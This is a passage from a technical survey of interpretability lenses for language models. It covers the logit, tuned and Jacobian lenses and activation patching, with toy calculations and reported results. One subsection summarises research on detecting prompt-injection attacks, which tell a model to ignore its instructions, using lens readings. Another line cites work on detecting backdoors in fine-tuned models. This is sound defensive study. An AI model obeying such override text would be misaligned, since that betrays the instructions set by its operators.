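The distinctions were much more stable. Tuomi chose anchor words for each side of a contrast, and the difference favoured the right ones in all 20 combinations of version and contrast. A researcher can therefore be more confident that a state separates hot from cold than that it contains any particular word from the list.

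However, anchor words can only confirm a distinction someone has already thought of, so they don't help much with an unexpected list of words, which is when a readout would be most useful. The models in this test were also small, and many of their top tokens were fragments, so the overlap might be higher in larger models. The result also applies less to plain logit lens readings near the top layer. The words there have to approach the model's next-token predictions, and training on the same text pushes those predictions towards the same answers.

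## The tuned lens and its learned translation for each layer

When Belrose and colleagues ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. This happened even though they used nostalgebraist's adaptation of the lens for GPT-Neo, which passes each intermediate state through the model's last layer before unembedding it. The logit lens also does badly on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where it often returns the input token.

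Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens, published in 2023, to correct two causes of such failures, which they call representational drift and bias.

### Drift and bias

**Drift** is a change from layer to layer in how the model represents the same information. To measure it in Pythia 12B, the researchers computed each layer's covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of hidden-state entries varies together. The matrices were less similar the further apart the layers were, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. This pattern was visible only after the researchers removed two entries with very high variance, which first appear at layer 4. The evidence for drift is indirect, because the covariance also changes when a layer adds new information without changing how it represents existing information.

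**Bias** is the gap between the average distribution the lens gives and the average distribution the model outputs. Let p(v) be the model's final probability for token v, averaged over all positions in a large text, and q(v) the lens's average at one layer. The bias at that layer is:

Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v

For example, if three tokens have average probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the final output, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the lens, the bias is 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25 bits. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. A bias of 4 bits means the lens typically gives a token one sixteenth of its final probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

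Bias makes it harder to treat the readings as a belief that changes with new evidence. If the lens always underrates "the" at layer 10, its probability will predictably rise in later layers, and a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Low bias alone doesn't make a readout good, because a readout that ignored the text and gave every token its average probability at every position would have no bias.

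### One affine map per layer

The logit lens in effect sets the updates from all later layers to zero. If those updates are far from zero on average, the lens applies the unembedding to a kind of vector it never receives in normal use.

Belrose and colleagues first replaced the zero with a learned constant vector b, one per layer. To correct for drift as well, they added a learned d × d matrix A. The tuned lens reading at position t after layer ℓ is:

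softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ · h(t, ℓ) + b_ℓ))

The tuned lens uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and the model's weights don't change. The formula is the logit lens when A is the identity matrix and b is zero. For GPT-Neo, the tuned lens also keeps the model's last layer.

It helps to write the corrected state as h + (A − I)h + b. The last two terms stand in for the updates from all later layers, and the lens has to estimate them from one hidden state with an affine map. The rotated toy model from the section on the logit lens shows what this does. There, layer 2 leaves the state (−5, 5), which the logit lens reads as "the", and layer 3 adds (19, −3). Two possible corrections are:

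| Correction | Corrected state | Top token | KL divergence from final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate back by 90 degrees | (5, 5) | Lyon, 66.5% | 0.53 |
| Add the constant (19, −3) | (14, 2) | Paris, 72.7% | 0 |

The first correction converts what layer 2 had computed into a form the unembedding can decode. The second adds layer 3's update. If layer 3 makes the same update for every input, training will favour the second correction because it matches the final output exactly. Real updates vary with the input, so a lens can learn only the part of the update that an affine map can predict.

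Each layer's matrix is also smaller than a new unembedding would be. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the matrix has about 17 million parameters, while an unembedding has 525 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings needed more training and often ended with worse perplexity.

### Training and the choice of positions

Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution, averaged over positions:

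loss for layer ℓ = average over t of KL(final distribution at t ‖ lens distribution at t and ℓ)

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. If the model's top prediction after "musical" is "instrument" and the text continues with "chord", the lens learns to predict "instrument". Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model has not learned.

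Each tuned lens was trained on part of its model's validation data when that was available. The lenses for GPT-2 and BLOOM were trained instead on the validation set of the Pile, a large collection of text. The documents were joined and cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. Every layer's map started as the identity and was trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65.5 million tokens in total. Training the maps for all of a model's layers took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

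Each layer has a single map, trained on every position in a chunk. The last position would have no target in ordinary language-model training, but it has one here because the target is the model's own output distribution rather than the next token in the text. The lens therefore needs no special treatment for the last position of a prompt.

At earlier positions, though, the choice of target limits what the lens can show. In "The capital of France is", the tuned lens at column 4 learns to match the model's prediction of what follows "France", such as "is" or a comma. Column 4 may also hold information about capitals that column 5 will use, but showing it would usually increase the loss, because any probability the lens gives to "Paris" must come from tokens the model predicts at column 4. In Tuomi's comparison of "The capital of Japan" with "The currency of Japan", a perfectly trained tuned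 lens would return "is" at "Japan" in both prompts and miss the difference that subtraction revealed.

Unusual positions also have little influence on the map. For example, each chunk has only one first position, so the enormous states there make up one training example in 2,048.

### The 2023 experiments

Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on GPT-NeoX-20B and on Pythia, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM models, using 16.4 million tokens for each. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its results varied less between separately trained models. In BLOOM 560M, perplexity fell substantially whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer. Bias was also much lower in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lens is trained to match the final output, so one would expect these improvements.

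The readings generally moved smoothly towards the final prediction, but how early they settled could depend on the text. For the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens gave very confident predictions at early layers once Pythia 12B had processed "It was the best of times". Belrose and colleagues suggest that the model had partly memorised the passage.

A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss was greater between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (rank correlation −0.78). This supports the idea that the maps correct for drift.

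Maps also transferred between models. The researchers trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, it diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna. On chat data, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning had apparently made very little change to the representations that the lens uses.

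**Directions that matter.** Low perplexity doesn't show that the lens relies on the same information as the model. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that had most influence on the lens:

1. Find the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most. To remove a direction, replace the state's component along it with the average over many texts.
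2. Repeat the search, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
3. Remove each direction from the model's own states, run the remaining layers, and measure the change in the final output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model, which is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on information the model doesn't use. However, the researchers removed each direction at all positions at once, so the measured effect on the model includes changes carried from one position to another. The test therefore can't show that a direction affected the output at its own position.

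In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, one position at a time. They then compared the directions in which the lens's distribution and the final distribution moved. These agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

**Detecting prompt injection.** A prompt injection attack adds text that tells the model to ignore its instructions. Belrose and colleagues recorded how the probabilities of the answer options changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B on nine tasks, and trained a detector on normal prompts only. The table gives some of the results for one type of detector. Each value is the probability that the detector rates an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one. The baseline uses the raw states of a single middle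 layer.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens usually detected the attack better than the logit lens. But the baseline did at least as well as the tuned lens on every task except ARC-Challenge, so detecting the attack rarely required decoding the states into answers.

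### The objection that the lens skips ahead

A lens trained to give the final answer may hide the steps that lead to it. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Do Llamas Work in English?* before anyone had measured it. They asked Llama 2 models to translate words, for instance from French into Chinese. With the logit lens, the English word "flower" appeared in the middle layers before the Chinese word replaced it near the top. They rejected the tuned lens because its training would teach it to turn "flower" into the Chinese word, and so "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

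*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) tested the objection on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing the logit lens and the tuned lens with the paper's own Jacobian lens, which decodes a state by its average effect on present and later outputs. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to think of Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments further down. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way up, and "Mars" appeared in some of its readings, but at lower ranks.

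Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be and outputs the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at 38 percent might mean only that the model is about to name a colour. Similar questions whose answers are less common colours would help distinguish a good guess by the lens from an answer the model has already found.

The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so the larger comparison is more informative. They assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the input nor the output, and checked how highly each lens ranked that word. The tuned lens did worse than both other lenses. It found almost nothing in two sets, where the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break and the next token gives little information about the intermediate word.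 The training target would lead one to expect this weakness at earlier positions.

They also found that in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and without the constant b, its readings were almost the same as the logit lens's. At these depths, then, the tuned lens improves on the logit lens by adding a shift that is the same for every input. The researchers put this less exactly, concluding that the tuned lens ignores the input. Training starts from the identity, so the result may depend partly on how long training runs. It also doesn't seem to hold for every model, since a constant shift can't easily explain the early success of the trained lens that Lombardo and colleagues used.

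Such a shift could still affect conclusions about early layers. Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens when they described early layers as guessing common tokens, but a constant that favours common tokens would produce similar readings even if the model had computed no such prediction.

### What the tuned lens measures

The reply to the objection is that the tuned lens measures how much of the final output an affine map can recover from one hidden state, and isn't meant to show intermediate steps. For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the recovered information is a finished answer or a good clue. For example, a program that saves time by stopping at layer 20 and outputting a token there needs a lens that predicts the final output well, even if it does so from clues.

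Belrose and colleagues also compared how much processing different questions need. For each question, they recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training the model had settled on its answer. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks they report, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The correlation was higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of those tasks.

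The tuned lens also doesn't always return the model's final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The accuracy of the tuned lens's predictions peaked at an intermediate layer, then fell to chance at the final layer. The lens had learned what later layers usually add on ordinary text, but those layers added something different on these prompts.

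The objection holds if we want to know which concepts the model uses on the way to an answer, or what an early position stores for a later one, because the tuned lens isn't trained to show either. It is harder to tell whether the model has "decided" by a given layer. If the tuned lens outputs "red" at an early layer, the state contains evidence for "red", but we have to edit the state to find out whether later layers depend on that evidence.

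The correlation of 0.89 doesn't resolve the objection, because it concerns directions that influence the output, whatever they represent. A direction that signals "a colour comes next" would pass the test. Gurnee and colleagues instead removed the direction that each lens assigns to the intermediate word in multi-step questions. Removing the tuned lens's directions had about half as much effect as removing the Jacobian lens's.

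### How recent comparisons rank it

In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the tuned lens was the best of the three at matching the model's next-token distribution at every depth, but the worst at finding intermediate words. They say that in their experience it added no useful information to the other two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors in fine-tuned models, repeat this objection, but they are not independent evidence because both cite the same work.

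The choice of lens often makes little difference when researchers use the readings as input to another calculation. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using features such as the entropy of the lens's distribution at each layer. The logit lens did slightly better than the tuned lens in all six combinations of three Llama models and two question sets, but the largest gap in the classifiers' ranking score was 0.798 to 0.770. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, also found no sign that switching to tuned lenses mattered much, though this was an exploratory check with one training run and 100 test prompts.

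The tuned lens hardly helps at positions that hold pieces of an image. *LatentLens* (2026) followed the 2023 recipe closely but trained only on image positions, about 1.15 million in total. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one combination of language model and image encoder, and was worse for the other three. This is probably because vision-language models usually aren't trained on what to predict at image positions, so their final output there is a poor target for the lens.

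*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that a tuned lens made readings slightly worse in four of six models. However, the lens used diagonal matrices, which can rescale each entry of a state but not mix entries, and its training minimised squared error instead of KL divergence. The restriction to diagonal matrices probably makes the failure weaker evidence that the information can't be decoded, not stronger evidence as the paper argues, because a full matrix might recover information that a diagonal one can't.

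The text used to train a lens can also affect its readings. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted lenses to texts in different languages and applied them to the same hidden states. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese versions of a lens fitted by ridge regression, a form of linear regression, disagreed on the top token for up to 94 percent of prompts. A tuned lens also learns its map from text, so an English word in its readings may come from the lens rather than the model. The logit lens has no training text, so Wendler and colleagues' results don't have this problem.

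## The Jacobian lens and effects on later outputs

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows what a state tends to make the model output, at that state's position or any later one, whereas the tuned lens estimates the model's next output at a position. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They compute it from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match any output.

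### A Jacobian in small numbers

A derivative gives the effect of a small change. If the input and the output are both vectors, there is one derivative for each pair of entries, and the Jacobian is the matrix that holds them all. Suppose that the upper layers of a model with a width of 2 turn the state (x, y) into the top state (xy, x + 3y). The Jacobian is then:

| | Per unit change in x | Per unit change in y |
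|---|---|---|
| First entry of the top state | y | x |
| Second entry of the top state | 1 | 3 |

When the state is (2, 1), the top state is (2, 5) and the rows of the Jacobian are (1, 2) and (1, 3). If we add 0.1 to both entries of the state (2, 1), the Jacobian gives a predicted change of (0.3, 0.4) in the top state. The true change is (0.31, 0.4). If we add 1 to both entries instead, the predicted change is (3, 4) and the true change is (4, 4). The Jacobian's estimate is called first-order because it is good for small changes and gets worse for large ones.

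The Jacobian also depends on the state. At (1, 4), its rows are (4, 1) and (1, 3). A different prompt usually produces a different state, and therefore a different Jacobian.

In a transformer, a change to h(4, ℓ) can alter the top state in column 4 and, through attention, the top states in columns 5, 6 and so on. Each pair of source and target positions therefore has its own Jacobian. The causal mask makes this Jacobian zero when the target comes before the source.

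### From many Jacobians to one lens

The J-lens combines all of these into one d × d matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ), over source positions t, targets t′ ≥ t and prompts

The reading at position t after layer ℓ is:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h(t, ℓ)))

If J is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested this in code and found a maximum difference of exactly zero between the two.

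Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a single Jacobian reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word when a state contains a certain direction and the way the model uses that direction in one particular prompt. Averaging should preserve the general tendency and cancel most of the prompt-specific effect.

To see what the later targets add, take the toy vocabulary from the section on the logit lens, with "is" in place of "the". The rows of the unembedding are (4, 0) for "Paris", (3, 2) for "Lyon" and (0, 3) for "is". Suppose that a state in column 4 has two averaged effects:

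- A, its effect on the top state of column 4, has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5).
- B, its effect on the top state of column 5, has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). An attention head in column 5 copies the second entry of the state into the first entry of its own column and doubles it.

For the state (0, 4), the readings are:

| Matrix used | Vector before normalisation | Paris | Lyon | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
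| Identity (logit lens) | (0, 4) | 1.1% | 19.3% | 79.5% |
| A only | (0, 2) | 1.1% | 19.3% | 79.5% |
| A + B | (8, 2) | 66.0% | 33.2% | 0.8% |

The logit lens shows that column 4 is about to output "is". The J-lens shows "Paris", which the state helps column 5 to output. Adding A and B discards the target position, so the J-lens doesn't show that "Paris" belongs to column 5. A word's appearance in a J-lens reading therefore doesn't indicate how soon the model might output it.

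*REVEAL* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program computes the derivatives on a fixed text. If changing a state would make the model write a different token, and that token would change the rest of the text, J doesn't include the effect.

### Sum or average over the targets

The formula averages over target positions, but the released code apparently sums over them. Du and colleagues, who used lenses fitted with the official library, report that it sums over targets and averages only over source positions and prompts. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as averaging over sources and prompts while "aggregating" the targets.

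The size of J hardly matters, since the final normalisation cancels it. What matters is how much each pair of positions counts relative to the others. In a text with three positions, the weights are:

| Rule | Each pair from source 1 | Each pair from source 2 | The pair from source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over targets, then average over sources | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One average over all six pairs | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
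| Average over targets for each source, then over sources | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The first two rules differ only by a constant factor, so they give the same readings if all the prompts are equally long. Du and colleagues, however, warn that replacing the sum with a uniform average over pairs would generally change the weights of the source positions. The third rule does change them, favouring late sources and the effect of each state on its own position. In a text with 112 usable positions, same-position pairs have 1.8 percent of the total weight under the first two rules and 4.7 percent under the third.

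The usual recipe uses prompts of equal length. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted all their lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia prompts of 128 tokens each, skipping the first 16 positions. Fitting a lens for a standard 64-layer model took about three hours on one to three Nvidia B200 GPUs. Fewer prompts may be enough. According to Braun and colleagues, a lens fitted on ten prompts already beat the established alternatives in the original study, and the suggested number in the reference code is about 100. The *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face has ready-made lenses for some open models.

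### Why an average of slopes can work as a readout

The Jacobian describes small changes, but the lens multiplies J by the whole hidden state. It isn't obvious why the result should mean anything.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a justification based on Stein's lemma, which states that a function's average slope equals the slope of its best straight-line fit when its inputs follow a normal distribution. For f(x) = x³, whose derivative is 3x², both slopes are 3 if x follows the standard normal distribution. If x is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 but the least-squares line has a slope of 0.6.

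On this view, J approximates the best linear prediction of the average of the top-layer states at the current and later positions. The approximation has errors because the upper layers aren't linear and hidden states don't follow a normal distribution. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink closer to the top layer. The larger errors in early layers may explain why J-lens readings are poor there.

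The argument treats later top states as a function of h(t, ℓ) alone. They also depend on the states in other columns, which are correlated with h(t, ℓ) because they come from the same text. A linear fit on h(t, ℓ) alone would attribute the effects of those other states to h(t, ℓ). The Jacobian avoids this because it measures the effect of changing one state while the others in that layer stay fixed. It is therefore a better guide to causes than a linear fit, but the two needn't be equal even if every state is normally distributed.

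The best-fitting line would also include a constant term, as the tuned lens does. The J-lens has none.

### What the readings show at different depths

Gurnee and colleagues fitted J-lenses to Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, using 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In the middle layers, they often showed concepts that were in neither the input nor the next token. In the last few layers, they switched to the next token, and the J-lens and the logit lens largely agreed.

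In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The tokeniser splits "crookedly", so at one point in the answer the latest token is "ook" and the next is "edly". At the position of "ook", the J-lens gave:

- **At intermediate layers,** words about the second task, such as "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused".
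- **Over a range of layers,** "orange" as the top token, with "lemon" sometimes among the other high-ranking tokens.
- **In the final layers,** "edly".

The reading "orange" means that the state points in a direction that, across many other texts, makes the model more likely to output "orange" at the current position or a later one. The model doesn't write "orange" anywhere in this sentence.

When the researchers told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readings at "ook" went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". These readings follow the order of the calculation, though none of them appeared in the model's output.

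When the prompt gave no instruction about a concept, the target words almost never came first in the readings. They appeared more often when the model was told to ignore the concept, and more often again when it was told to think about it. Merely mentioning a concept could also make it appear in the readings almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. A reading of "orange" is therefore good evidence that the state contains something about oranges, but weaker evidence that the model is following an instruction to think about them.

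Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what the model says by adding them to hidden states. In one prompt, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. Adding the "lightning" direction throughout the user's message made the model report lightning when its answer reached the point of naming the thought, but not earlier. The direction made the model ready to say the word when the question called for it.

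### How much comes from later positions

Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results held when they limited the J-lens to each state's own position (the present-token variant), kept attention weights fixed, or averaged over different numbers of prompts. If the J-lens works because it includes later outputs, the present-token variant should do worse.

In a similar test on Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues first measured the squared norm of the Jacobian for every pair of positions. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. The large values lay mostly along the diagonal, where source and target are the same or close together, and at a few positions that influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

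They then built lenses from different sets of pairs, using the same 200 texts each time, and scored them on six sets of prompts. The first score is the average number of layers, counting down from the top, over which the lens's top token stays the actual next token. The second is the average number of cells in the grid whose top ten tokens include a known intermediate concept.

| Pairs used | Layers showing the next token | Cells showing the concept |
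|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Largest 20 percent | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Largest 1 percent | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

The same-position lens found the concept in 91 percent as many cells as the full lens. Much of what the J-lens adds may therefore come from translating a state into the top layer's directions rather than from including effects on later outputs. On prompts that required more than one reasoning step, however, the same-position lens found the concept in only 13.3 cells, compared with 16.6 for the full lens and 16.8 for the lens without same-position pairs. These are the prompts on which one would expect a model to store a word at one position for use at another.

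Yan and colleagues hoped that removing the diagonal would separate next-token predictions from concepts, but it weakened both. They call the work unfinished. The second score also has no control for unrelated words, so a lens that shows common words in many cells could get a high value.

### Pushing an answer and swapping a country

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the two lenses as tools for editing Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. Each lens gives a direction for every word w. For the logit lens, it is w's row of the unembedding, written u. For the J-lens, it is Jᵀu, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Among steps of equal length, a small one along Jᵀu does the most, on average, to move present and later top states towards u. (Some studies also multiply u by the gain of the final normalisation, which changes the direction.)

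In the toy model, J = A + B has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.5), so the J-lens direction for "Paris" is (4, 8). The logit lens direction is (4, 0). Adding them to a state in column 4 has these effects:

| Direction added | Effect on column 4's top state | Word it favours there | Effect on column 5's top state | Word it favours there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, (4, 0) | (4, 0) | Paris | (0, 0) | none |
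| J-lens, (4, 8) | (4, 4) | Lyon | (16, 0) | Paris |

The logit lens direction changes the output at the edited position, and the J-lens direction mostly changes the output at the next position. Zahedi and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma.

Their prompts gave five examples of countries and their capitals, then ended with a line such as "Q: France" and an "A:" for the model to complete. They tried two edits:

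1. **A push** adds the direction for a different capital, such as "Tokyo", to the state at the last position. The added vector is as long as the state itself. The push succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes "Tokyo".
2. **A swap** changes the state at the position of "France". It removes the part of the state that lies along the "France" direction and adds twice that amount along the "Japan" direction. The swap succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo", which it still has to work out from "Japan".

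The push worked on at least 90 percent of prompts from layer 7 onwards with the logit lens direction, but reached that level only at layer 28 with the J-lens direction.

The swap gave the opposite result. Swapping with the J-lens direction made the model output the new country's capital for 73 percent of pairs at layer 20, its best layer. The logit lens direction worked for 2 percent of pairs at that layer and at most 6 percent at any layer. Random edits of the same size as the J-lens swap never worked. To set an upper limit for any edit to a single state, the researchers replaced the whole state with the one from a prompt about the new country, which worked 99 percent of the time.

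The results on their other tasks differed, particularly for the swap:

| Task | J-lens push works from layer | J-lens swap, best layer | Whole state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 27 | 1% | 88% |

The logit lens push worked from layer 6, 7 or 8 on all four tasks.

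In Gemma's lower and middle layers, a word's J-lens and logit lens directions have little in common. Their average cosine similarity is 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, but 0.79 at layer 33. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the J-lens direction represents a word as an input to later reasoning, while the logit lens direction represents it as an output. There is little left to reason about at the last position, so a push there needs the logit lens direction.

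The late success of the J-lens push is still surprising, because J also includes the effect of each state on its own output. One possible reason is that the summed effects on later positions dominate J, as in the toy model. Another is that the push adds a vector as long as the state itself, which is too large for a first-order estimate to predict its effect reliably. The J-lens swap, by contrast, moves the state by only 1 to 5 percent of its length. Repeating the push with a same-position lens and with smaller steps would help distinguish between these explanations.

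The swap works only within a range of layers. After layer 21 or 22, later positions already contain the relevant information from the country's position, so editing that position no longer changes the answer. These results come from one model, apart from a small test on Gemma-3-1B that showed the same pattern. In that test, the J-lens swap worked for 90 percent of pairs and the logit lens swap for 23 percent.

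### Models that repeat their layers

Wang and Reid applied the J-lens to two looped models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn, whose logit lens readings depended so much on the block, repeats a core of four layers. Wang and Reid counted each pass through a layer as a separate layer, which gave Ouro 192, and compared the results with those of an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B.

When J measured effects on Ouro's final state, the lens produced only punctuation in the first three loops. When J instead measured effects on the state at the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop onwards. The information was present, but J couldn't trace it across the end of a loop. In Huginn, J could trace effects across only about two repetitions of the core.

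The averaging explains part of this. Different prompts have similar Jacobians close to the target layer, but the Jacobians differ more further away, and effects with opposite signs cancel. If a direction raises an entry of the top state by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another, the average is zero, although the direction changes the state in both. The same decline with distance occurred in the ordinary model.

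A few directions can still survive the averaging. Wang and Reid used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", which never mentions Italy. In Qwen, they used J to map a middle-layer state 39 layers higher. The result had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the actual state there, but "Italy" was still readable. Mapping a state from Ouro's second loop to its third gave a higher similarity, 0.31 to 0.45, but "Italy" was not readable. Similarity to the actual state is therefore a poor test of whether J preserves a particular word.

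Ouro's training probably explains the loss, because it rewards the model for having a readable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore seems to convert its results into output form, and the next loop has to convert them back. So a J-lens reading can be blank or meaningless even when the state holds information, because the path to the chosen target is too long or too nonlinear.

### The workspace claim

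Gurnee and colleagues use the J-lens to argue that language models have something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory is the idea that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They define a "J-space" as the set of all vectors made by adding together a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space part of a hidden state never accounted for more than 10 percent of its variance.

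The researchers then extracted a vector for each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about them, and split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. But when they used it to replace the item the model had chosen in a category such as sports, the new item reached the top five predictions in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they used the remainder, scaled to the same size.

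The difference is large, but its sign is unsurprising, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The claim that these directions also have a special role in reasoning needs other evidence. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and say the resemblance to the brain's workspace is only partial.

### Words the lens can't represent well

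**Words with several senses.** J averages over contexts, so it preserves the effects a word has consistently. A country's name has much the same effect wherever it appears. In Zahedi and colleagues' tests, the J-lens ranked the country's name first or second at its own position from layer 1. In the antonym and translation tasks, it ranked the word at its own position only about 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 in the two tasks. "Flat" has 24 senses in the database the researchers used, while "decorative" has one.

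This also fits the failed swaps. Replacing the whole state changed the answer in most cases, so the state contained the word, but not in a direction that J preserved. Only one of 100 antonym swaps worked. Changing "undue" to "rural" produced "urban", but only between layers 18 and 20, after the J-lens had begun to show both words and before the needed information had passed to later positions. The researchers suggest checking that the J-lens shows a word at its own position before using the word's direction for a swap.

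**Concepts longer than one token.** J-lens directions correspond to rows of the unembedding, so the lens can only return single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt that described a black hole without naming it and asked for its boundary, the event horizon. At layer 24, "black" ranked eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" wouldn't capture word order, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

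Concept Lens treats high-ranking tokens as the beginnings of possible phrases and has the model complete them given the original prompt. It then runs each phrase through the model in a fixed, unrelated text, extracts a vector for it, and compares that vector with the original hidden state. In tests on 2,400 prompts with a hidden multi-token concept, the correct phrase ranked in the top ten at some middle layer for 36.6 percent of prompts, averaged over five models. The figure was 21.7 percent for an existing method that compares hidden states with a prepared list of concepts.

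Concept Lens did even better, at 54.5 percent, when it started from the R-lens. This variant of the J-lens computes the derivatives differently to limit the build-up of errors over many layers. But when Braun and colleagues used both lenses to measure a model's uncertainty, they found that the R-lens was no better in the early layers.

Most of Concept Lens's failures came from its search for candidate phrases. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. The hidden states usually contained enough information to recognise the phrase, even when their top tokens didn't lead the method to propose it.

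## What earlier positions store and pass to the last one

In the country and capital prompts, the model predicts the capital at the last position, but the country that determines the answer appears earlier. Swapping one country for another at that earlier position usually changed the capital Gemma-3-4B-it predicted, so the last position must receive information from there. To find out what information it receives and in which layers, researchers mostly edit hidden states.

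### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and save the hidden states.
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
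3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the state at one layer and position with the saved one. The model computes everything above and to the right of that state as usual.

If patching in a saved state changes the answer to "Paris", that state contained enough information to change it. In one demonstration, patching in the state at "Tower" after layer 20 changed the answer this way. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for that state, but the patch moved the whole state, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered, if either did.

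Many studies use a damaged version of the same prompt instead of a second prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* measures the effect as a percentage:

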